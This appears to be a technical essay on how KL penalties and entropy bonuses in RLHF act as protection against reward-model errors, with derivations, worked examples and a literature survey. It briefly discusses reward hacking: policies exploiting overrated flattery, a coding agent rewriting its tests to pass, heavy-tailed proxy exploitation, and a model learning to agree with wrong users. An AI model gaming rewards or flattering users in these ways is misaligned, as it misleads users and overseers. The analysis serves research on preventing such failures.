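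With an average budget and a linear classifier, the worst case is exactly the average logistic loss plus ε‖w‖₍*₎, for any ε. If we measure a move by the largest change in any feature, this is the Lasso penalty, added outside the loss at full strength, as in the last column of the first table. The penalty doesn't fade for confident examples because the adversary can move one summary in a thousand by 100. The classifier is then confidently wrong about that summary, and its loss of almost 700 raises the average by about 0.7. So the Lasso overestimates the harm from small changes to every input, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but it gives the exact worst case when the adversary can make enormous changes to a few inputs.

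The exact result needs a loss with a maximum slope (its *Lipschitz constant*). *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) adds the condition that the loss approaches this slope far from the data, where the adversary can exploit it. Squared error gets steeper without limit, so its worst case under an average budget is infinite. For a general network with a Lipschitz loss, ε times the Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on the increase in loss. This bound can be very loose because the steepest slope may occur at inputs that nobody will encounter.

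A designer can also start from the threat and derive the penalty, as Leong, O'Reilly and Soh (2025) did in *Optimal Regularization Under Uncertainty*. They studied problems such as recovering a medical image from corrupted measurements, where a good regularizer assigns low values to signals that resemble real data. With a finite data set and no allowance for error, the optimization favors a regularizer that memorizes the data, and it has no solution. An average-move budget adds ε times the regularizer's Lipschitz constant, provided the regularizer's shape meets a certain condition. As the budget grows, reflecting less trust in the data, the best regularizer approaches the ordinary length of the signal, which is the norm that ridge uses and treats all directions alike. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) obtains related penalties for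 trained reconstruction methods, but as upper bounds on the worst case, not equalities.

### An adversary that can only reweight

Distribution shift can also mean that familiar cases become more or less common. Namkoong and Duchi, in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*, studied an adversary who leaves every example as it is but changes how much each one counts. The *chi-squared divergence* limits the change. It is the average, under the new weights, of the ratio of new to old weight, minus one. If this may be at most c, the worst average loss is

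$$\text{mean loss}+\sqrt{c}\times\text{standard deviation of the loss}$$

In the proof, the new weight of example i out of n is (1 + uᵢ)/n, where the uᵢ add up to zero and the average of their squares is the chi-squared divergence. The average loss then rises by the average of uᵢ times example i's deviation from the mean loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most √c times the standard deviation of the losses, and the adversary reaches the bound by making uᵢ proportional to the deviation.

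If half the examples have loss 1 and half have loss 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. With c = 0.25, the adversary gives the harder half three quarters of the weight, and the average loss rises to 2.5, matching the formula. With c = 4, the formula gives 4, which would require negative weights on the easier half because no loss exceeds 3. The equality therefore holds only when no loss is too far below the mean relative to the spread. For bounded losses, Namkoong and Duchi proved that the equality holds with high probability if the variance is large enough for the sample size n. Otherwise, the formula overstates the worst case by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, provided the adversary's budget also shrinks at that rate.

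In the classification experiments, preparing for the chi-squared adversary improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. But this adversary can only reweight examples already in the data, however large its budget. Preparing for it therefore offers no protection against new kinds of input, which a Wasserstein adversary can create.

### Language models and the fixed label

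Developers of language models use a form of adversarial training for safety, in which they look for prompts that lead the model to harmful answers and then train it to respond acceptably. In Mądry and colleagues' objective, the adversary changes the input x while the label y stays fixed, so whoever trains the model must already know the right response to every altered input. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to asking for new labels from "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

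The theory of distribution shift often makes the same assumption. When Wang, Gao and Xie analyze how well their method generalizes, they set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so their adversary can never change a label. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt do the same for classification and note that their equivalence no longer holds if the labels are uncertain.

The assumption is reasonable for small changes to images, and there is some evidence that training on it teaches networks to see more as people do. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses experiments by Guy Gaziv and colleagues in which alterations that changed the answers of adversarially trained image classifiers also changed the answers of people who saw the images briefly. The post suggests that better training may eventually remove the strange errors that adversarial examples expose. The experiments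 also show a limit to copying the original label onto altered images. Changes with a length of up to 30 were enough to make people disagree with that label, whereas two typical photographs in the data set differ by about 130.

A commenter on the post objected that adversarial training needs a limit on what the adversary may do and correct labels for the results, and that we have neither for open-ended behaviour. If the adversary stands for a very capable AI searching for situations that score well, it is unclear what limit would apply. We also can't assume that a situation close to one people have rated deserves the same rating. Asking people about each new situation would be slow and expensive, and their judgments may have adversarial examples too.

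Ordinary questions raise the same problem. "Can my mother take aspirin for a headache?" and "Can my toddler take aspirin for a headache?" differ by one word but need different answers. The assumption is easier to defend for a narrow rule, since a request for help with a crime remains one when misspelled or translated. For helpfulness or honesty in general, nobody can list the changes that leave the right answer unchanged.

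If the original label is wrong, adversarial training spreads the mistake. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, and developers train a reward model to give every rewording of an answer the same score. The reward model will then overrate the wrong answer more consistently, including in wordings that no rater saw.

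## Which reward errors does a KL penalty guard against?

The adversary behind a KL penalty changes the reward itself, whereas the adversaries in regression and image classification changed the data or the inputs and mostly left the right answers alone. The KL adversary can make a response look much better than it is if the reference policy rarely gives that response, but only slightly better if the response is common. The limit on this inflation grows slowly, though, as responses get rarer.

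Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations use the KL penalty as of 2026. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), justifies the penalty as protection against the reward model's errors. We can derive mathematically which errors it protects against and how large they may be.

### The objective and its solution

Write π₀ for the reference policy. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy that solves

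$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula, solve it for r and substitute the result into the objective. As Lambert shows, the objective then becomes

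$$\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, which achieves a value of λ log Z.

If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at λ = 0.1. A response that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

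In practice, training code computes the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) by subtracting the token's old log probability from its new one and multiplying the result by λ. Over a whole response, these amounts add up to λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from each summary's score.

### From the penalty to an adversary

The *convex conjugate* links the KL penalty to an adversary. The KL divergence is a convex function of the policy, so its graph curves upward like a bowl. At every point, the bowl is exactly as high as the highest of the straight lines that touch it from below, so these lines describe it completely. The convex conjugate records, for each slope, how far below zero a line must start to just touch the bowl. Here each line has one slope for each response, and these slopes are the adversary's changes to the reward.

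Let Δr(y) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response y, so a negative Δr(y) raises the reward. If the true reward is r − Δr, then Δr is the reward error. Brekelmans and colleagues' derivation has four steps.

1. Write the penalty as the highest of its lines. For the KL divergence this gives

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\max_{\Delta r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta r/\lambda}]-1\big)\Big)$$

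The last part, λ times the bracket, is the conjugate. Subtracting the penalty from the average reward turns the maximum into a minimum, so the penalized score is the lowest value, over all choices of Δr, of the average of r − Δr plus this conjugate. An adversary chooses the cuts Δr to make the score as low as possible, but the conjugate adds back an amount that grows exponentially with the cuts.

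2. Find the worst cuts. Setting the derivative with respect to each Δr(y) to zero gives π(y) = π₀(y)e^(Δr(y)/λ), and therefore

$$\Delta r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

3. Work out what these cuts cost. The reference-weighted average of e^(Δr/λ) is now the sum of all π(y), which is 1, so the price is zero.

4. Replace the price with a limit. Suppose the adversary pays nothing, but may only use cuts for which

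$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\Delta r/\lambda}\big]\le 1$$

The cuts from step 2 satisfy this limit, and no other cuts within it do more damage. If the average is below 1, the adversary can increase every cut by the same amount until the average reaches 1, which increases the damage. The price is then zero, so by step 1 the damage is at most λ times the KL divergence.

For every policy, then,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;=\;\min_{\Delta r:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\Delta r/\lambda}]\le 1}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\Delta r]$$

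The limit depends on the reference policy and on λ but not on π, so the uncertainty set is the same for every policy. Other sets also yield this penalty. The training code subtracts exactly the amount given by the formula in step 2, so training proceeds as if the reward model had overrated each summary by that amount.

The result is older than RLHF. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved a version of it for a single decision. They were studying agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option, and used the KL divergence to measure the effort of moving away from a habitual policy. Their imaginary adversary faces the exponential penalty from step 1. They left out the factor λ in front of that penalty, so their worst cuts all differ from those above by the constant λ log λ, which doesn't affect the best policy. Husain,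 Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to decisions over many steps and to any convex penalty on the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues then turned the adversary's penalty into a limit, which lets us say which rewards are in the set.

### Two responses

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with probability 0.5 each, their proxy rewards are 1 and 0, and λ = 1. Then Z is (e + 1)/2, or 1.859. The best policy gives the first response with probability 2.718/(2 × 1.859) = 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269.

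The adversary's worst cuts are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 for the first response and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.620 for the second. They use up the budget exactly, since the average of e^0.380 and e^−0.620 is (1.462 + 0.538)/2 = 1. After the cuts, both responses are worth 0.620 (1 − 0.380 for the first and 0 + 0.620 for the second). The penalized objective is also 0.620, which is the average proxy reward of 0.731 minus the KL divergence of 0.111.

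Other policies do worse against the adversary who is worst for them:

| Probability of each response | Worst cuts | Rewards after the cuts | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (reference) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 and 0.269 (best) | 0.380 and −0.620 | 0.620 and 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.588 and −1.609 | 0.412 and 1.609 | 0.532 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 and unlimited increase | 0.307 and irrelevant | 0.307 |

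In the last row, the policy never gives the second response, so the adversary can raise that response's reward without limit and use almost the whole budget to cut the first. If the policy keeps giving both responses, raising the second one's reward also raises the policy's expected reward, which works against the adversary. Ortega and Lee conclude that randomizing protects against such an adversary, whereas an agent that only maximizes expected reward can always settle on a single option.

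Only the best policy, π*, leaves both responses worth the same after the worst cuts. This always happens with a KL penalty, because the worst cut to each response under π* is r(y) − λ log Z, and subtracting it from r(y) leaves λ log Z. The policy π* and these cuts form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. When both responses are worth 0.620, no other mixture earns more, and against the mixture of 0.731 and 0.269, no other permitted cuts lower the expected reward further. The best policy therefore hedges against the case in which the reward model had no basis for preferring the first response.

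The penalty strength λ sets how large a reward error training guards against. At λ = 10, the policy barely moves from the reference, giving the two responses probabilities of 0.525 and 0.475, and its worst-case expected reward is 0.512. At λ = 0.1, it gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time and its worst-case expected reward is 0.931, but the adversary can lower the first response's reward by no more than 0.07.

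### What exactly is guaranteed?

For every true reward in the set, the policy's average reward is at least its penalized score. The highest possible penalized score is λ log Z, which is at least the reference policy's average proxy reward because the reference policy incurs no penalty.

Training can make the policy worse even when the guarantee holds. In the example, suppose the true rewards are 0.4 and 2. The errors are then 0.6 and −2, and the average of their exponentials is 0.979, so this reward is in the set. The trained policy earns 0.731 × 0.4 + 0.269 × 2 = 0.83, which is above the floor of 0.62 but below the 1.2 that the reference policy would have earned. This happens because the reward model scored the worse response higher, and training made that response more likely.

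The set also excludes some harmless errors. If the exponential average of the errors is at most 1, their ordinary average is at most zero, so the proxy cannot overrate the reference policy's responses on average. A reward model that scores every response one point too high violates this condition, although it leads to the same policy as an accurate one.

An error outside the set can still leave a floor, but a lower one. If the reference-weighted average of e^(Δr/λ) is a finite number K above 1, subtracting λ log K from the error on every response brings the average back to 1, so the floor falls by λ log K. For the reward model that scores everything one point too high, the floor falls by one point. If the errors on the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, it falls by σ²/(2λ). With σ = 1, that is half a point at λ = 1 and five points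 at λ = 0.1. If very large errors are common enough, K is infinite and there is no floor.

### How much can the proxy overrate a response?

Take one response with reference probability p. Its own term in the budget is p·e^(Δr/λ), and the other terms are never negative, so this term alone cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$\Delta r\le\lambda\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The same inequality holds for a group of responses if the reference policy assigns the group total probability p and the proxy overrates every response in it by at least Δr.

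| Reference probability | Largest overrating in the set |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1λ |
| 50% | 0.7λ |
| 10% | 2.3λ |
| 1% | 4.6λ |
| One in a million | 13.8λ |
| One in a trillion | 27.6λ |

A KL penalty thus assumes that the proxy is nearly exact on what the reference policy almost always does, and that it gets less reliable as behaviour gets rarer. That is a sensible pattern for extrapolation error, but the error the penalty allows for grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. It allows only three times as much error for behaviour found in one in a million responses as for behaviour found in 1% of them. If a rare response is unlike anything in the reward model's training data, the error could grow by far more than that.

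A KL penalty guards less well against a bias that many answers share. Suppose one in ten of the reference model's answers flatters the user, and the reward model overrates all of them. The set of rewards that the penalty guards against includes none in which these answers are all overrated by more than 2.3λ. Even an overrating of λ fits only if the reward model underrates other answers. The flattering answers would use 0.1 × e = 0.27 of the budget, leaving 0.73 for the other 90%, so the reward model would have to underrate those by at least about 0.21λ on average. The amount subtracted in training depends on how far flattery has spread. If it rises from 10% to 50% of answers, with each flattering answer becoming five times as likely, the penalty on each is λ log 5 = 1.6λ. Wherever the reward model's bonus for flattery exceeds this kind of penalty, the policy still gains by flattering more.

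For a single long text, the limit is much looser. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each one probability 1/2, the whole response has probability 2^−100, and the set allows an error of up to 69λ. But reward training rarely singles out one exact string. It usually makes a style or habit more common, so the tighter limit for groups usually applies.

### The entropy bonus

Reinforcement learning often uses a different regularizer, the *entropy bonus*, which adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective so that the policy keeps exploring. Entropy is the average of log(1/probability) and is highest when all actions are equally likely. With n possible actions, the KL divergence from a uniform policy is log n minus the entropy. Since log n is constant, the entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform reference lead to the same policy.

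With an entropy bonus, every action has reference probability 1/n. By the limit above, the implicit threat model therefore allows the proxy to overrate any one action by up to λ log n, which is 1.39λ for four actions. This makes no assumption about where the reward is more reliable. For a language model, a uniform reference would treat fluent sentences and random strings of tokens alike.

The constant log n has caused some confusion because it changes which reward errors the policy appears to guard against, but not the policy itself. If we apply the duality directly to the entropy bonus, the worst cuts in the two-response example are −0.313 and −1.313. Because these cuts are negative, the adversary appears only to raise rewards, and both responses end up worth 1.313. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this is the source of a surprising claim in earlier work by Benjamin Eysenbach and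 Sergey Levine, that a stronger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust. If we instead write the penalty as a KL divergence from the uniform policy, the set of rewards available to the adversary always includes the original reward and grows with λ.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary in a small grid world. The agent moves up, down, left or right, earning 5 for picking up a pill, losing 1 for stepping into water and otherwise getting nothing. They trained agents with entropy bonuses of different strengths and computed the worst-case reward change for every move. On the square just left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, toward the pill, and raises it for moving up or down, toward the water. After these changes, all four moves are equally good once later rewards count too, as in the two-response example. An agent trained with a strong bonus withstands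 larger cuts than one trained with a weak bonus, but its penalized score is lower. The agent with the weak bonus heads almost straight for the pill.

### Decisions over many steps

In a task with many steps, the budget applies separately in each state. On every square of the grid, the adversary can lower the reward of some moves only if it raises the reward of others. Husain and colleagues proved that the regularized policy is then also an ordinary optimal policy for the adversary's reward, so we can describe it without mentioning a penalty.

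The researchers also tested whether entropy helps when the reward is wrong. In one simulated task, an agent must swing a pendulum upright. Wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, they raised it by about 5, so bad positions looked much better than they were. They trained agents on the altered reward and scored them on the true one over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy gave better results than none, but too much hurt performance. They found the same pattern with a simulated running robot when they raised every reward of zero or below by about 3.

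These results don't really test the guarantee. The pendulum's reward depends almost entirely on its position and speed, so the alteration overrates every action in a bad position by about the same amount. The exponential average there is about e^(5/λ), far above the limit of 1 at every strength tested. Entropy may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration. Husain and colleagues mention smoother objectives and more stable training as benefits that their theory does not address.

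The pendulum also shows that this kind of penalty guards against a reward that overrates some actions compared with others in the same state, but not against one that overrates the state itself. This gap is harmless for a language model that answers a single question, because the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the model doesn't choose its prompts. But an agent that works through many steps influences which states it reaches, and it can steer toward an overrated one through a series of ordinary-looking actions.

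### Training without the penalty

Some developers now omit the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two examples from 2025. Hu and colleagues improved a model's reasoning with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from training on long chains of reasoning, arguing that a model can be allowed to move far from where it started if this improves its reasoning.

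In the dual problem, as λ shrinks to zero, so does λ log(1/p) for every response, and the adversary's set no longer contains any reward under which the proxy overrates a response. Removing the penalty therefore assumes that the proxy never does. That assumption is easier to defend when a rule checks the answer to a mathematics problem than when a network predicts what people will like. But a rule can also overrate a response, as when a coding agent gets full marks by rewriting its tests.

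The paper on regret optimization goes further and argues that training with a KL penalty still maximizes the same flawed proxy reward, only over a smaller range of policies close to the reference. It recommends correcting the reward instead. The duality partly answers this objection, because it shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to a correction of the reward. But that correction isn't based on evidence about where the reward is wrong. At the optimal policy, the amount subtracted from each response's proxy reward is that reward minus a constant. Two responses to the same prompt with the same proxy reward therefore get the same correction, even if a hundred people rated answers like the first and nobody rated any like the second.

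## Does finding a hidden adversary tell us anything?

Almost any penalty has a hidden adversary, including the KL penalty. Suppose a designer subtracts a point from every response that contains the letter e, simply because they dislike the letter. The designer is unknowingly guarding against a reward model that overrates those responses by up to a point. That is no reason to favor the penalty, and the adversary behind the KL penalty may be no more informative.

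### From errors to penalties and back

Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, gave the general theorem behind this objection. Let 𝒟 be the set of reward errors that a designer considers possible. For a single response, the worst case over this set is

$$\min_{\Delta r\in\mathcal D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\Delta r]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\max_{\Delta r\in\mathcal D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta r]$$

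The last term is the largest average error that the policy could incur, called the *support function* of 𝒟. So preparing for any set of reward errors means subtracting that set's support function as a penalty. Derman and colleagues proved this for tasks with many steps, in which the adversary picks its errors separately in each state.

For example, suppose the vector of errors, with one entry per response, can be anywhere in a ball of Euclidean radius α around zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest average error is α‖π‖, which the adversary reaches by making each error proportional to the response's probability. The norm ‖π‖ is 1 for a policy that always gives the same response and 1/√n for one that spreads evenly over n responses, so this penalty favors variety. It involves no reference policy, because the limit on errors is the same for familiar and unfamiliar responses. If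 two responses have proxy rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy always gives the first when α is at most 1, but gives it only 69% of the time when α is 2.

We can also start from a penalty and recover a set. Apart from technical exceptions, any convex penalty is, like the KL penalty, the highest of the straight lines that touch it from below. Since a policy's probabilities add up to 1, we can add each line's starting height to all its slopes and get the same line without a starting height. Each line is then the average of some list of reward errors, and the penalty λΩ(π) is the support function of the set

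$$\mathcal D=\big\{\Delta r:\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta r]\le\lambda\,\Omega(\pi)\ \text{for every policy }\pi\big\}$$

For the KL penalty, this is the same set we derived from the convex conjugate. But the argument used no facts about raters, language models or how reward models fail.

If the set may depend on the policy, the penalty doesn't even need to be convex. For each policy, we can choose a set whose only member is the proxy reward minus the penalty, so the "worst case" equals the penalized score by construction.

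Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved an equally easy result in the other direction. For any collection of rewards, if π* is the policy with the best worst case over it, then training with an entropy bonus of strength 1 on the reward log π* returns π*. So an entropy bonus can solve every robust problem of this kind, but we must already know the solution to write down the right reward.

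### One penalty, several uncertainty sets

Even for a fixed penalty, the adversary's set isn't unique. Derman and colleagues derived the KL penalty from a set that limits each response separately, so that the proxy may overrate response y by at most λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)). In the earlier two-response example with λ = 1, the proxy can overrate the first response by at most 0.380 and must underrate the second by at least 0.620. An accurate reward model therefore falls outside this set. It falls inside the larger set of Brekelmans and colleagues, which limits only an average over all responses. Both sets have the same worst case, 0.620, so anyone who assumed the penalty covers only the smaller set would expect failures where the guarantee still holds.

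A similar ambiguity lies behind the claim that a stronger entropy bonus may make a policy less robust. For n responses, Eysenbach and Levine limited the adversary by a sum, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues, who treated the bonus as a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, limited it by an average:

$$\sum_y e^{\Delta r(y)/\lambda}\le 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_y e^{\Delta r(y)/\lambda}\le 1$$

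As λ grows, fewer errors satisfy the limit on the sum and more satisfy the limit on the average.

Both calculations are right because they concern different floors. The table shows the floors in the two-response example. It also shows what the policy would earn if the true rewards were 0.3 and 0.8, in which case the reward model would prefer the wrong response.

| λ | Floor with the entropy bonus | Floor with the KL penalty | Reward actually earned |
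|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 7.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The entropy floor includes the bonus, so it rises with λ. A policy can earn 7.44 in a problem with proxy rewards of 1 and 0 only if the reward model has scored the responses far too low, and few rewards meet that condition. The KL floor falls as λ grows, so more rewards meet it. Here the true reward meets it only at λ = 10.

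We can test whether stronger regularization helps without using the sets, by comparing how the policies score on the same true reward. In the table, more regularization helps because the proxy ranks the responses wrongly. If the proxy were accurate, going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 10 would lower the reward from 1.00 to 0.52. I would still use the KL version to describe the threat, since a set of possible rewards that excludes the accurate one makes little sense.

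### Other explanations of the same term

Researchers have explained the KL penalty in several ways that don't require an adversary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference policy as both a language prior and a trust region, within which updates are safe. It also says the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. These explanations use the same formula but imply different conditions under which developers could drop the penalty.

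Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior and e^(r/λ) as evidence, which makes the optimal policy a Bayesian posterior. On this view, the KL penalty is necessary even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and the model loses its variety and ability to express uncertainty.

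Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimize a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success and that calling the method reinforcement learning is "just a redescription". One could also call the adversary a redescription. But the Bayesian formula also holds for any reward, even one that shouldn't count as evidence. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ, whereas in the adversarial reading λ sets the size of the errors.

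Other researchers value the penalty mainly because it limits how far training moves the model. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often produces incoherent text, because the model has so many possible outputs and so few of them earn a reward. The history of the method fits this view. In the 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert recalls that the first RLHF project on language models didn't use a fixed λ. A controller raised λ when the KL divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, by at most 2% at a time. This procedure sets λ without estimating how wrong the reward might be.

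If the KL penalty is a brake, developers can replace it with a different brake. Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't use a KL penalty toward a reference model. Instead, they limit how far the model drifts from the version that generated the current training samples, because that gap causes most of the instability in long tasks with many tool calls. While developing TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out.

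The penalty may also preserve what the reference model can already do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty the objective does not refer to the base model, so training risks *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less.

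In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep the harm from spreading to other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and giving them more weight helped only by making the model worse at the medical task. Of the seven methods they compared, the best tradeoffs came from a KL penalty computed on the good examples and from direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but neither method removed the tradeoff.

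In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which any answer a user proposed was right. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. A KL penalty again looked promising, but a method that removes the part of each update that would affect the good examples did better. The results varied widely over six training runs. To stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors, the researchers needed good examples about common divisors, because examples on more distant subjects did not prevent it.

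Reward errors can't easily explain these results, because the models learned from fixed examples without a reward model. The experiments also suggest that a penalty mainly protects behaviour on prompts similar to those on which developers measure the penalty.

| Purpose of the penalty | When developers could drop it |
|---|---|
| Guarding against reward errors | The proxy doesn't overrate responses that training can reach |
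| Updating a prior | They only want the highest-scoring response |
| Keeping training stable | Something else keeps the updates stable |
| Preserving earlier behaviour | Nothing worth keeping is at risk, or the model stays close to its start anyway |

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that report better performance without a KL penalty, but their results fit every row of the table. Lambert considers automatically checked rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which the adversarial reading requires. But variety also matters less when a mathematics problem has one right answer, and newer training methods restrain the policy in other ways. Lambert also cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that, even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to find the policies closest to the original model among those that solve a new task.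 A penalty can serve several purposes, so evidence for one doesn't refute the others.

### What can the adversary predict?

The existence of an adversary proves nothing, as the objection says, but the particular set of reward errors it can choose from has implications we can check. We could collect human ratings of responses with and without the letter e, and we would presumably find that the reward model doesn't overrate the letter. The KL penalty implies that the reward model overrates a habit found in 10% of the reference model's answers by at most 2.3λ. If raters consistently favor such a habit by more than that, we know where to look for problems. Explaining the penalty as a prior, a brake or a means of preservation gives no comparable number.

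A test of this kind must use errors that come from somewhere other than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and then scored them on the worst reward in the set, which is the original reward minus log π. Only agents trained with an entropy bonus did well. But the entropy bonus trains an agent to maximize exactly the average of this reward, so the experiment shows little more than that the training worked.

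Their experiment with a robot that puts a peg in a hole is more informative. They searched for the most damaging place to move the hole, within a given distance. Agents trained with and without the entropy bonus both coped with small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the agent with the bonus succeeded, apparently because it had learned many routes to the hole. Neither succeeded at larger distances. The researchers found this limit by experiment rather than deriving it from the theory.

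A theorem that gives an equality supports stronger predictions than one that gives only a bound. For reward errors and convex penalties, the penalized score equals the worst case, so for every error outside the largest set 𝒟, some policy earns less than its penalized score, though training need not produce that policy. For changes in the environment, such as a moved hole, Derman and colleagues show that the exact penalty also depends on the rewards the agent expects later, so a penalty on the policy alone doesn't reproduce the worst case. Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound for such changes, and it applies to an agent that trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one it should earn. A lower bound guarantees some protection but can't be used to predict failure, because the agent may withstand far more than the bound guarantees.

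An exact penalty can also save computing time. In a small maze, Derman and colleagues took 54.8 seconds to evaluate a policy by solving the worst-case problem at every step, and 0.02 seconds using the equivalent penalty. They chose the set first and derived the penalty from it, so the triviality objection doesn't apply to their work.

In other cases the adversary is only an analogy, because the training does not optimize the objective in the theorem and so does not produce the best hedge against the KL adversary. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that even an unbiased estimate of the KL penalty from samples can push the model in the wrong direction, depending on where developers put it in the calculation. Some of these setups made training unstable or led to collapse.

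The floor still holds despite such mistakes, because the equality holds for every policy, however it was produced. A developer can compute the floor for any finished model, even one trained without a penalty, by taking its average proxy reward and subtracting λ times its KL divergence. If the true reward, as measured by human ratings, is below that number, the reward model's errors lie outside the set for that λ.

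## Where does the KL penalty's assumption fail?

A KL penalty with weight λ guarantees a lower bound on the true reward only if the average of e^(Δr/λ) over the reference policy's responses is finite, where Δr is the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. If the average is finite but enormous, the bound is too low to be useful. Because the error is in the exponent, one very large error on a rare response can dominate the average. When λ is small, as it usually is today, so can a moderate error on a fairly common response.

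### Errors with heavy tails

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. Formally, that probability multiplied by e^(sx) grows without limit for every positive s. Financial returns are one example. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, the average of e^(Δr/λ) is infinite at every λ, so no penalty strength provides a floor.

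Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, that policy earns almost no more true reward than the reference policy, because a tiny KL divergence then allows only a tiny gain in average true reward.

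To construct the policy, the proof sets the reference policy's average proxy reward to zero and fixes a gain c and a high threshold t. The probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t is q.

1. Raise the total probability of these high-scoring responses from q to c/t. Keep their proportions among themselves, and scale down all other responses evenly.
2. Each high-scoring response earns more than t, so together they contribute at least (c/t) × t = c. As t grows, the average proxy reward therefore rises by at least c.
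3. The KL divergence is at most (c/t) log(c/(tq)). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average by about 10 or more, for a heavy tail and an exponential one. The divergences are measured in nats because they use natural logarithms.

| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if q = e^(−t) (exponential tail) |
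|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

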